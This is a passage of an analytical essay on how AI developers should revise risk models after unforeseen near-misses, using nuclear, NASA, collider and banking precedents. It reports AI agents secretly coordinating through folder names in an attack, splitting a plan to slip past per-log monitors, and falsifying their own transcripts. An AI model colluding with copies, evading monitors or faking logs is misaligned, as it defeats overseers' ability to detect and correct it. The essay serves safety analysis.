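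Refilling the reserve after a near-miss is a reasonable default for AI. A developer that draws the reserve down instead keeps its old estimate of total risk, which for AI is probably a guess, so the near-miss doesn't affect its decision. The developer should choose a rule before any near-miss occurs, because afterwards it will know which rule keeps the total under the ceiling and could choose it for that reason.

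Fixing the newly discovered problem may matter more than the choice of rule for adjusting the reserve. In NASA's guidance, when newly discovered scenarios push known risk above the requirement, engineers add safeguards and recalculate. If that doesn't work, they refer the problem to more senior managers, who can relax the requirement only if changes to the organization or program justify a smaller margin. Suppose the developer in our example seals off the shared file store, which cuts the risk from the new pathway from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The modeled risk falls to 5 in 10,000. With the reserve added, the total is 6 if the developer draws the reserve down, 9 if it refills the reserve, and 10 if it keeps completeness at one half, so the total doesn't exceed the ceiling under any of these rules.

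All three rules leave the estimates for the old pathways unchanged, and none accounts for reduced trust in the method that produced the list.

### Whether AI has any similar systems

Everett and Dezfuli's method requires a belief about the total risk. They don't consider this much of a constraint, arguing that someone with no such belief would have no grounds for suspecting unknown causes. But an unmodeled near-miss gives a developer good grounds for suspecting them, and it doesn't show what the total risk is. The method suits rockets because most engineered systems are, as they say, "evolutionary, rather than revolutionary", so engineers can start from the failure rate of the last design.

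The obvious comparison is with earlier AI models, none of which has caused a catastrophe. Ten years without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only yearly probabilities above about 26 percent. Ruling out probabilities above the invented developer's ceiling of 0.1 percent with the same confidence would take about 3,000 years.

The developer could instead borrow the ratio of total to known risk from another industry. NASA similarly suggests using factors derived from rockets in low Earth orbit for other kinds of missions. Applying them to AI is a much bigger extrapolation, because AI agents can look for ways around a safeguard, as the agents did in July 2026, and a faulty rocket part cannot. NASA's factors also range from 1 to 10, so the developer's total could be anywhere from 4 to 40 in 10,000.

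The range is too wide to show that the developer is under its ceiling. But a regulator could reasonably ask why the developer's list should be as complete as the lists for mature rockets or for new rockets built from familiar technology.

### Whether the figure is arbitrary

NASA accepts that the size of the margin is partly arbitrary. It sets cost and schedule reserves to give 70 percent confidence that a project will stay within them, but for safety it uses a best estimate. It explains that including unknown risks adds so much uncertainty that a high-confidence figure would be hard to justify. The guidance also comes from a small sample. Benjamin and colleagues studied the histories of only four rocket programs in detail, and other methods of analyzing the same launches have given significantly different failure rates.

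Leaving out the reserve is no less arbitrary, because that sets it to zero. This is a good argument against zero, but it doesn't show that 4 in 10,000 is right. A developer can make the choice of reserve matter less by reporting the modeled risk and the reserve separately, so that readers can substitute their own figure. It can also report the total risk for several reserves. If the total is under the developer's ceiling with a reserve equal to the modeled risk, but over it with a reserve twice as large, readers will know that the decision depends on a guess.

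### Whether a reserve is an excuse not to look

A developer with a large reserve might feel that it had already dealt with unknown mechanisms. This danger is greatest if it draws the reserve down after each discovery, because its total can then stay the same after several surprises. The other two rules raise the total whenever the developer adds a mechanism to the list, which gives it a reason to file a strange near-miss under an existing pathway. Stelling and colleagues found that no AI company had committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk, so an incentive to avoid finding them could do real harm.

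One solution is to start the reserve high and lower it only after outside teams have searched hard for missing mechanisms and found few. A developer that had no such search done would have to keep the full reserve, which would leave less room under its ceiling for modeled risk.

NASA also allows a program to reduce its margin by dealing with conditions that tend to hide risks. These include overconfidence, poor communication, unnecessary complexity, inadequate review, and reusing technology without understanding how the new use differs. The invented developer had at least the last of these problems, since it tested its safeguards against one agent at a time and then ran ten copies together. Testing the safeguards against groups of agents would be a good reason to reduce the reserve, unless the tests revealed a worse problem.

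## Which other estimates relied on the same assumption

A reserve for unknown causes does not change the estimates for pathways already in the risk model, but the near-miss may have shown that some of those estimates are wrong. The hypothetical developer, for example, tested its barrier and its monitor against one agent at a time, which made sense only if copies could not pass messages. After an unmodeled near-miss, the developer should therefore first find the assumption that the near-miss disproved, re-estimate every number that relied on it, and leave the other numbers alone for now.

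Raising every estimate by the same factor would be easier but less accurate. If the developer doubled its three original estimates, the modeled risk would rise from 4 to 8 in 10,000, still under the ceiling of 10. But nothing in the notes justifies doubling the estimate for a criminal group making a biological weapon, and the estimate for an escaping agent may need to rise more than tenfold. Nuclear engineers faced the same problem in 1975, when a single fire disabled safety systems they had counted as separate.

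### The Browns Ferry fire

On March 22, 1975, two reactors at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were running at full power. To add cables, workers had opened a seal in the wall between the Unit 1 reactor building and the cable spreading room, which lies below the control room. NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975) explains that they had put in a temporary seal and were checking it for leaks with a candle. The plant kept the air pressure slightly higher in the cable spreading room, so air flowed through any leak toward the reactor building. The flame ignited the polyurethane foam seal and then the cables.

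The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a group critical of nuclear power that quotes the official investigation, says that about 15 minutes passed before the alarm and that the plant had conflicting emergency phone numbers. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Fire Protection for Nuclear Power Plants*, the fire burned for almost seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety.

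Each reactor had two divisions of safety equipment, so that one could take over if the other failed. Nuclear Engineering International reports that circuits in both divisions failed and that lights on the control panels gave false readings. Lochbaum (2016) recounts in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's. Operators improvised by lowering the pressure in Unit 1 so that they could cool it with a condensate booster pump. The water level fell from about 16 feet above the fuel to about 4 feet, and the core could have melted if it had kept falling.

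### What the Reactor Safety Study made of it

The Reactor Safety Study was then in draft. Its analysts had given no probability for a large electrical fire, because they judged that such a fire was unlikely to start, that firefighters would contain it, and that the separation between cables would prevent a large release of radiation. After the fire, the US Environmental Protection Agency asked for a thorough examination of failures with a common cause. The analysts responded with a calculation in the NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975).

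They concentrated on the most dangerous period, when the controls for the reactor's pressure relief valves had failed or could have failed. For the core to melt, four efforts all had to fail within about two hours:

| Effort | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Restart a steam-driven cooling pump | 0.4 |
| Open a bypass line to let in more water | 0.3 |
| Repair a backup system that could also pump in water | 0.4 |
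| Lower the pressure through the relief valves | 0.06 |

Multiplying the four gives about 0.003. There had been one such fire in roughly 200 reactor-years, so the analysts multiplied 0.003 by 1 in 200 and got about 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. That was about 20 percent of their figure for all other causes, 5 in 100,000. They concluded that the fire did not affect the validity of the study.

The analysts multiplied the four probabilities as if the repairs were independent, much as engineers had treated the two divisions before the fire. They reasoned that the plant had enough staff to work in several places at once. But a shared problem such as thick smoke could have slowed every repair. When the analysts made three of the repair times 50 percent longer in a sensitivity test, the result rose to 5 in 100,000, as high as all the other causes together.

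Later estimates were much higher. In *Fire PRA Maturity and Realism*, Siu, Coyne and colleagues cite a 20 percent probability that a fire like the one at Browns Ferry would damage the core, with other estimates ranging from 3 to 40 percent. The lowest is ten times the 1975 figure. In analyses that plant owners submitted for 20 reactors between 2008 and 2013, the estimated chance of core damage from fire averaged about 4 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and fire made up about 70 percent of the total risk of core damage. In an earlier round of reviews, about a third of plants reported more risk from fire than from internal events such as equipment failures, according to the industry research institute EPRI.

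Siu and colleagues think the recent figures may be too high. For example, three of the models they examined predict roughly 0.1 fire-related reactor shutdowns per reactor-year, while the actual rate is about 0.03. They can't say how much this inflates the estimates of core damage. They still describe fire as a significant risk, which is hard to reconcile with the 1975 conclusion.

The fire undermined any estimate that multiplied the probability of one division failing by the probability of the other failing. It gave analysts no reason to change their estimates of how often a pipe breaks or a single pump fails to start. In response to the fire, the NRC now requires plants to protect at least one set of shutdown equipment from fire, and requires designers of new reactors to assume that a fire disables everything in the area where it breaks out.

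### The beta-factor model

In the same year as the fire, the engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple way to include shared failures in a risk model. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables all the safeguards at once, and the rest affect that safeguard alone. If two safeguards each fail with probability Q, then

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

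The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that both safeguards fail separately. If β is zero, the result is Q², which the invented developer used to calculate the risk of an agent escaping. Its barrier and monitor each fail with probability 1 in 100, so it estimated the risk at 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of the failures are shared:

P(both fail) ≈ 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081

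This is about 10.8 in 10,000, so the escape pathway alone puts the developer over its ceiling. The barrier and the monitor each still fail 1 time in 100, so the developer could test them separately for years without noticing the problem.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Escape pathway, per 10,000 | Modeled risk with all four pathways, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 percent | 3.0 | 9.0 |
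| 7 percent | 7.9 | 13.9 |
| 10 percent | 10.8 | 16.8 |

The last column includes the new pathway for cooperation between copies, at 3 in 10,000. Its first row assumes no spillover, so adding that pathway doesn't change the old estimates. With a β of 10 percent, correcting the old escape pathway adds 9.8 in 10,000 to the modeled risk, more than three times what the new pathway adds.

Shared failures also reduce the value of extra safeguards. If failures were independent, a third safeguard with the same failure rate would cut the escape risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. With a β of 10 percent, it would cut the risk only from 10.8 to 10.0 in 10,000, because the shared cause would defeat all three. The developer would do better to remove the shared cause, for instance by sealing off the file store.

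The 10 percent is invented, but nuclear analysts can estimate β from failure records. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for a pair of motor-driven pumps, about 1.1 percent of the events in which a pump fails to start involve both pumps. When the cause is environmental, such as smoke or extreme temperature, the figure is 3.5 percent. Each shared event counts as a failure of both pumps, so these figures correspond to β values of about 2 and 7 percent, the middle rows of the table. Even these records are becoming sparser, as US plants had 164 shared failures from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020.

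An AI developer has no such record, and its β could be higher. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. An agent that can get through the barrier may therefore be unusually good at fooling the monitor. The developer had this reason to doubt independence before it found the notes.

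Jackson and colleagues warn that a model of such links may need new parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. That is a fair objection to reporting 16.8 in 10,000 as a measurement. But the developer can see that it has a problem without knowing β exactly, because its modeled risk passes the ceiling once β exceeds about 3 percent, and it has no evidence that β is below that.

The beta-factor model is most useful when analysts suspect a common cause but can't identify it. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the model to software in reactor control systems. It describes shared failures as needing both a common cause and a coupling mechanism that connects the components. After the notes incident, the developer knows one coupling mechanism, the file store, and can add it to the risk model as a variable that affects both safeguards.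 Ma and colleagues recommend the same for known dependencies in digital control systems. The developer should then use β only for the common causes it hasn't identified, so that it doesn't count the file store twice.

### Tracing two broken assumptions in AI

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face violated two assumptions that many AI estimates could share: that separately run agents do not cooperate, and that their logs are accurate. Some estimates depend on one assumption, some on both, and others on neither.

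| Estimate | Assumes no cooperation? | Assumes truthful logs? | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hardest attack an agent can carry out, from tests of one agent | Yes | Only if graders rely on logs | Test groups of agents |
| The chance that several safeguards fail together | Often | No | Allow for shared failures |
| The chance that a monitor catches a harmful plan | Yes, if it reads one agent's log at a time | Yes | Lower it until new tests are done |
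| The margin of error on a failure rate | Yes, if the runs could communicate | No | Widen it |
| The past rate of misbehavior | No | Yes | Treat it as a minimum |
| The number of criminal groups seeking a biological weapon | No | No | None |
| The chance that thieves get in with a stolen staff password | No | No | None |

A monitor that reads one log at a time can miss a plan that several agents have divided among themselves, because each agent's part may look harmless. A developer could test for this by giving a group of agents a forbidden task, letting them split it up, and checking how often the monitor detects it. Until then, the developer should not apply a detection rate from single-agent tests to groups.

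The margin of error depends on how many independent observations there are. If n agents work in groups of m, and the correlation between outcomes in the same group is ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent agents. In the earlier example, the developer ran 400 copies in groups of ten, and all four attempts to alter the company's code came from one group. The estimated correlation is about one-third, so the 400 copies count as only about 100, and the margin of error on the rate of attempts should be roughly twice as wide. An estimate of ρ from a single cluster is itself very rough.

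Some corrections lower the estimated risk. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face joined after reading that an attack was working, so anyone who treated each agent's decision as independent would overestimate how often an agent attacks when it is alone. This evidence should lower the risk estimate for single agents and raise it for groups.

An agent can make its own logs misleading. METR found that agents had worked out how to run one command while their transcript appeared to show another. This casts doubt on estimates based on the commands in a transcript, but not on estimates based on network traffic recorded by a machine the agents couldn't reach.

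The logs are still useful, since METR found falsified passages in only about 7 percent of transcripts. Suppose a developer has 1,000 logs, finds rule breaches in 20, and fears that another 70 are false. If each of those 70 omits a breach, the true number is 90. This estimate is close to a worst case, because the agents METR studied had a strong motive to falsify their transcripts and shared the tools to do it. A developer could narrow the range by comparing a random sample of logs with independent records.

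The last two rows of the table need no correction because their evidence comes from outside the AI system. The messages agents left one another do not make police and intelligence reports on criminal groups any less reliable. But if the developer later gives agents access to staff passwords, it will have to reconsider the estimate for theft.

### A register of assumptions

Tracing an assumption is easy in a model with three pathways, but a real model may have hundreds of estimates made by people who have since left. Jackson and colleagues suggest keeping a system that records the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for each assumption, and the modelers' confidence in it. The people maintaining the model can then see which assumptions new information is most likely to have invalidated.

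For the invented developer, part of such a register might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Estimates that use it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies cannot pass messages between test environments | Design documents, but no test | Medium | Barrier fails; monitor fails; both fail | A file that one copy writes and another reads |
| The barrier and the monitor fail independently | None | Low | Both fail | Any cause that disables both |
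| Logs show what agents did | Spot checks | Medium | Monitor fails; count of past near-misses | A log that disagrees with network records |
| Thieves need a staff password | Security review | High | Theft of the AI system | A break-in without one |

The notes contradict the assumption in the first row, so the developer re-estimates the three numbers listed there. It must then recalculate the risk from the escape pathway, which depends on those numbers, and the modeled risk, which depends on the escape pathway. If the developer set its reserve as a proportion of the modeled risk, the reserve changes too, but the estimate for theft does not. The developer can stop when no other number depends on one that has changed.

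Jackson and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis, in which analysts vary an input and see how much the result changes. If the barrier's failure probability doubles to 1 in 50 and the safeguards remain independent, the probability of the escape pathway rises by only 1 in 10,000. Raising β from zero to 10 percent adds almost ten times as much, so when experts' time is short, the developer should investigate the link between the safeguards first.

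A register also helps in deciding when to update a risk model. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that a fixed schedule is not enough. A much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack or the failure of a core assumption should each prompt a revision. The register could also keep a safety case current. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given purpose. If an assumption fails while the system is in use, the register could show which parts of that argument no longer hold.

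Leong developed a working version of this idea for other safety-critical systems. In one demonstration, Leong tagged the uncertain parts of a fault tree for a wheel brake system, ranked them by priority, and planned how to resolve them. After peer reviews and interviews with practitioners, Leong concluded only that the approach's feasibility was "plausible". Someone also has to maintain the register and have the authority to act on it. Jackson and colleagues note that useful information, such as incident databases and records of how customers use an AI system, may belong to different organizations.

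### Assumptions nobody wrote down

Like the record of exclusions, the register can hold only the assumptions that people have noticed. The NRC group that reviewed the Browns Ferry fire wrote that many things "now deemed evident" had not been evident before (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976, *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*). In the July attack, agents exchanged messages by creating folders in a store of software packages, using only the permissions they needed to install software. A developer might well have recorded that its agents were isolated without considering that they could communicate through folder names.

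A broad entry, such as "Agents have no way to communicate", helps here too. The estimates depend on that assumption, and messages in folder names violate it even if nobody had foreseen that channel.

Analysts can also find some unnoticed assumptions by checking the model's formulas and data. Wherever the model multiplies two failure probabilities, they can ask what makes the failures independent. Leaving out a leak term means assuming that the listed paths are the only ones. For each number in the data, analysts can ask who or what recorded it and whether the AI system could have altered it. These checks would have revealed both assumptions that the July attack violated, at least in a model that multiplied failure probabilities and took its data from agents' logs.

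An assumption can also be hidden in an expert's judgment. An expert who puts the chance of an escape at 1 in 10,000 may be picturing a single agent without realizing it, and the formula wouldn't show this. The developer can ask experts to explain their reasoning, but experts can't report an assumption they don't know they are making. Some estimates may still be wrong after the developer has corrected every one it can trace.

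## How far one surprise should lower trust in the whole model

After the hypothetical developer has corrected every estimate it can trace to the failed assumption, it still has to decide how much to trust the rest of its model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide a formula for this kind of doubt. When experts put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they have really estimated that probability on the assumption that their argument has no serious flaw. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

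P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The experts estimate only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then contributes a one in a million chance of catastrophe. This is a thousand times the experts' figure, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

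The invented developer's figure of 4 in 10,000 is much higher than one in a billion, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the risk model would hardly affect it, but a larger chance would. Suppose the yearly probability of catastrophe is 4 in 10,000 if the risk model is sound and 1 in 100 if it isn't.

| Chance that the model is sound | First term, per 10,000 | Second term, per 10,000 | Total, per 10,000 |
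|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 3.96 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 95 percent | 3.8 | 5 | 8.8 |
| 90 percent | 3.6 | 10 | 13.6 |

The total risk reaches the ceiling of 10 in 10,000 when trust in the model falls to about 94 percent. The developer therefore passes at 95 percent and fails at 92, but few people could say which of those figures better describes their trust in a risk model.

### The collider case

Ord and his coauthors applied the formula to particle colliders. Critics feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), in New York State, might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without having destroyed the Moon or stars. A 1999 analysis based on this argument put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

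That analysis had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole analysis would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing one, which is more than a million times the estimated risk.

The safety argument for RHIC had a gap. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe the Earth if such a disaster had destroyed it. After correcting for this, they found that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original bound. The experts had been too sure of their argument, but the flaw did not mean that the collider was dangerous. How much a flaw matters depends on P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is unsound.

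Ord and colleagues worked backward from an acceptable level of risk for the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They knew of no argument that the chance was that low, and called for more analysis.

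*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who had coauthored a safety analysis of the LHC, mentioned probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk. A number that small makes the first term of the formula effectively zero, so even an error by a factor of a billion billion would not noticeably change the total.

The analysis that Mangano wrote with Steven Giddings was more convincing than that number because it gave three arguments for safety. They argued that any black holes the LHC made would evaporate. If not, the black holes would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster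 would require all three arguments to fail. An AI developer could also give several arguments for safety, but the extra arguments would add little if they all assumed that agents cannot communicate.

One objection to the formula is that a flawed argument may have overestimated the risk. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but reply that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. This reply is weaker for an estimate of 4 in 10,000, which could easily be too high. An unmodeled near-miss is a better reason to revise upward, because omitting a failure mode can only make the modeled risk too low.

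### Judging whether the argument is sound

Retractions give a rough idea of how often scientific arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, but many flawed papers go unnoticed, so serious flaws are probably more common than the estimate suggests.

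To judge a particular argument, Ord and colleagues divide its soundness into three parts:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

A risk estimate depends on an adequate theory, an adequate model built on that theory, and correct calculations. In 1999 a calculation error destroyed a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In the 1954 hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, the model was wrong. Its designers were experts in the relevant physics and knew how dangerous a mistake would be, but they left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.

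A near-miss of a kind missing from the risk model should lower the developer's trust mainly in the model's structure. It gives no new reason to doubt the arithmetic. Paying another team to build a new list of failure pathways would therefore do more to restore trust than paying it to repeat the calculations, which would help little.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish the probability in a safety claim from confidence in the argument for it, much as a weather forecast differs from the forecaster's record. They analyzed a fragment of an argument that an AI system cannot help with cyberattacks. All seven parts of the fragment had to hold, so to be 95 percent confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3 percent confident in each part.

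If the invented developer's argument also had seven independent parts, and the developer was 99 percent confident in each, its overall confidence would be only 93 percent, which would put it over its ceiling on the figures in the table above. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high confidence in judgments about the future. They tried replacing human experts with language models to make the estimates easier to reproduce, though a reproducible estimate can still be wrong.

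### What one surprise is worth

To work out how far trust should fall after a near-miss, the developer can compare two hypotheses about its modeling method. Suppose the developer starts with an 80 percent chance that the method omits 5 percent of the total risk, and a 20 percent chance that it omits half. Suppose also that each mechanism's share of near-misses equals its share of the total risk. The next near-miss then has a 5 percent chance of coming from an unmodeled mechanism under the first hypothesis and a 50 percent chance under the second.

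After one unmodeled near-miss, Bayes' theorem gives

P(omits half | surprise) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 0.71

If the modeled risk of 4 in 10,000 is 95 percent of the total, the total is about 4.2 in 10,000. If it is half, the total is 8 in 10,000. Weighting the two totals by their probabilities gives an estimate of 5.0 in 10,000 before the surprise and 6.9 in 10,000 after it.

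| Evidence | Chance that the method omits half the risk | Estimated total, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No near-misses | 20 percent | 5.0 |
| One near-miss by a listed pathway | 12 percent | 4.7 |
| One unmodeled near-miss | 71 percent | 6.9 |
| Two unmodeled near-misses | 96 percent | 7.9 |

The effect is much smaller than in the first table, even though trust in the better hypothesis falls from 80 to 29 percent. This is because a model that omits half the risk is off by a factor of two, while the first table assumed that an unsound model would be off by a factor of 25. The developer therefore needs to estimate both how likely the model is to be wrong and how wrong it could be.

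These totals apply before the developer estimates the risk from the notes between copies. If its experts put that risk at 3 in 10,000, the original list captured at most four-sevenths of the total risk and missed at least 43 percent, which rules out the first hypothesis. The estimated total, including the new pathway, then rises to 8 in 10,000.

### What the answer depends on

A developer that initially saw a 1 percent chance that its method omitted half the risk would raise that to 9 percent after one surprise, and its estimate of total risk would rise from 4.2 to 4.6 in 10,000. If it had started at 50 percent, it would go to 91 percent, and its estimate of total risk would rise from 6.1 to 7.7 in 10,000. With these two hypotheses, a surprise has the greatest effect on a developer that starts at about 24 percent, so the example's starting point of 20 percent produces nearly the largest effect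 possible.

The second surprise adds less than the first because the developer is already fairly sure of the worse hypothesis, and the total can never exceed 8 in 10,000. That limit is artificial, since the early Space Shuttle analysis that Everett and Dezfuli cite missed most of the risk. Suppose the developer moves one percentage point of probability from the "omits half" hypothesis to a third hypothesis, that the method omits 90 percent. The estimated total starts at 5.3 in 10,000, rises to 8.9 after one surprise, and reaches 12.4 after two. The second surprise now adds almost as much as the first and pushes the total over the developer's ceiling. Much of this increase comes from a hypothesis that began with a 1 percent chance.

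The sampling assumption is also doubtful, since records of near-misses are selective. Let u be the share of risk that the method omits, and let r be the number of recorded near-misses per unit of risk from unlisted mechanisms, divided by the same figure for listed ones. The chance that a near-miss is unmodeled is then

r × u / [r × u + (1 − u)]

With r = 1, this equals u. If unlisted mechanisms produce ten times as many recorded near-misses for the same risk, surprises are common even with a good model, so one surprise raises the chance that the method omits half the risk only to 40 percent, and the total to 5.7. If they produce a tenth as many, one surprise raises the chance to 81 percent and the total to 7.3. The developer can investigate which case is closer by checking how it learned of each near-miss.

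Near-misses by listed pathways are also evidence about the model, so a developer that updates only after surprises will lose too much trust in it. In the original two-hypothesis example, four such near-misses are enough to cancel the effect of one surprise, bringing the chance that the method omits half the risk down to 16 percent. Repeated sightings of the same mechanism, such as OpenAI's encounters with unauthorized message boards, are not independent evidence about how much else a developer's list might lack.

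### When the safeguards worked

So far, the calculation has treated an unmodeled near-miss only as bad news. A developer could object that catching the incident before it did serious harm is evidence that the safeguards work.

People are much more likely to find near-misses reassuring than alarming, according to *Interpreting Near Misses* from AIHA, a US association for workplace health professionals. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that managers fail to learn from near-misses because they count them as successes. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who see a near-miss as a disaster that didn't happen tend to underestimate the danger.

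The optimistic reading of a near-miss is sometimes correct, but even good data may not show whether it is. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes a month of surveillance at four US airports. No aircraft collided on the taxiways, but at John F. Kennedy International Airport aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision in eight of 148,883 interactions. An airline could take this as proof that its crews avoid collisions or as a warning that they will eventually fail to.

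The formula can represent both readings. An unmodeled near-miss lowers P(A), the chance that the model is sound. Catching it lowers P(X | not A), because a safeguard that stopped one unlisted failure might stop others. In the first table, a fall in trust from 99 to 90 percent raised the total from 5.0 to 13.6 in 10,000. To cancel that rise, P(X | not A) would have to fall from 100 to about 14 in 10,000.

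A single success is not enough evidence for such a large reduction. Suppose the developer initially considered every success rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely for its staff catching unlisted failures. One success raises the expected rate from 1/2 to 2/3, so the chance of missing the next failure falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If P(X | not A) falls in the same proportion, it becomes 67 in 10,000 and the total is 10.3, which is still over the ceiling. A developer that already trusted its safeguards would learn even less from one success.

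The safeguard also deserves credit only if it would probably work again. PreventionWeb gives the example of a house that escapes a mudslide because of where the trees happened to grow. If the engineer found the notes during a routine check of the file store, the developer can reasonably expect that check to catch similar problems, but not if the engineer found them by opening the wrong folder.

### How wrong experts have been about their own uncertainty

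The developer also needs a realistic starting value for its trust in the model. A useful guide is how well experts' confidence has held up in the past, and the evidence is discouraging even in physics. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2012, a reprint of a 1986 paper) compared measurements of constants such as the speed of light with later, more precise ones, and counted how often a new result fell more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old one. This should have happened about 2 percent of the time if the old error bars were right and errors were normally distributed. New results often fell outside the old error bars.

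Different risk models can omit the same failure mode, just as independent teams can make the same mistake. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value about 17 kilometers per second below the modern one.

People do worse when they estimate uncertainty by judgment. In typical experiments, experts and members of the public gave ranges meant to contain the true value 98 percent of the time, but 20 to 45 percent of true values fell outside them. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyzed more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners, and found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident despite strong incentives to be accurate.

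For rare disasters, the errors can be much larger. Plous writes in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that NASA's official estimate before the Challenger accident was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. At that rate, the chance of losing a Shuttle within 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000, yet Challenger was lost on the program's 25th flight. The program's eventual loss rate of 1 in 68 was roughly 1,500 times the official estimate.

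Plous chose the Shuttle example because the estimate was so bad, so it doesn't show how wrong the typical risk model is. Overconfidence also doesn't always mean underestimating danger. Friedman found that national security officials were especially prone to false positives (believing things that turned out to be untrue). This evidence is a good reason to widen the ranges around expert estimates and to distrust claims of 99 percent confidence in a new model, but not to multiply every risk by the same number.

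### A penalty fixed in advance

People may disagree about what a surprise means. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes how organizations that try to learn from rare events must balance agreeing on what happened against interpreting it correctly. One solution, which bank supervisors already use, is to agree on the consequences of a surprise beforehand, as with the reserve.

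The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, requires any bank that uses its own value-at-risk model to test that model against actual results. A day counts as an exception when losses exceed the model's figure. This should happen on 1 day in 100, so an accurate model should have two or three exceptions in 250 trading days. The supervisor then multiplies the model's capital requirement by a factor that depends on the number of exceptions. The committee's *Internal models approach* sets out the current scale, which took effect in January 2023.

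| Zone | Exceptions in 250 trading days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why there are three zones. With a single cutoff at five exceptions, supervisors would wrongly reject an accurate model 10.8 percent of the time and wrongly accept a model that produces exceptions on 2 days in 100, instead of 1, 43.9 percent of the time. A higher cutoff would reduce wrongful rejections but increase wrongful acceptances.

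The Committee chose the multipliers to bring a faulty model roughly back to its intended standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that losses exceed the model's figure on 2 percent of days. If losses follow a normal distribution, the bank needs about 13 percent more capital to reduce that to 1 percent of days, which roughly matches the increase in the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70. The Committee also took into account that extreme losses may be more common than a normal distribution implies.

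Two other rules deal with what the model leaves out. If a risk factor that the bank couldn't model caused a loss, the bank may ask to have the exception disregarded, provided it had already set aside more capital for that factor than it lost. The bank must also compare the daily profits and losses its risk model produces with those from fully revaluing the same positions, partly to detect missing risk factors. If the correlation between the two falls below 0.7, the trading desk must calculate its capital with a standard formula instead of its model.

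An AI developer could not simply copy the multipliers, because the highest is only a third above the lowest, while a missing mechanism could raise total risk many times over. Banks also get a new observation every trading day, whereas a developer may wait months for a near-miss.

The developer could still borrow the method for setting zones. Suppose it holds a review after every ten near-misses and accepts a risk model that omits 5 percent of the risk. Applying the Committee's statistical cutoffs to ten near-misses gives the following zones, again assuming that near-misses are independent and occur in proportion to risk.

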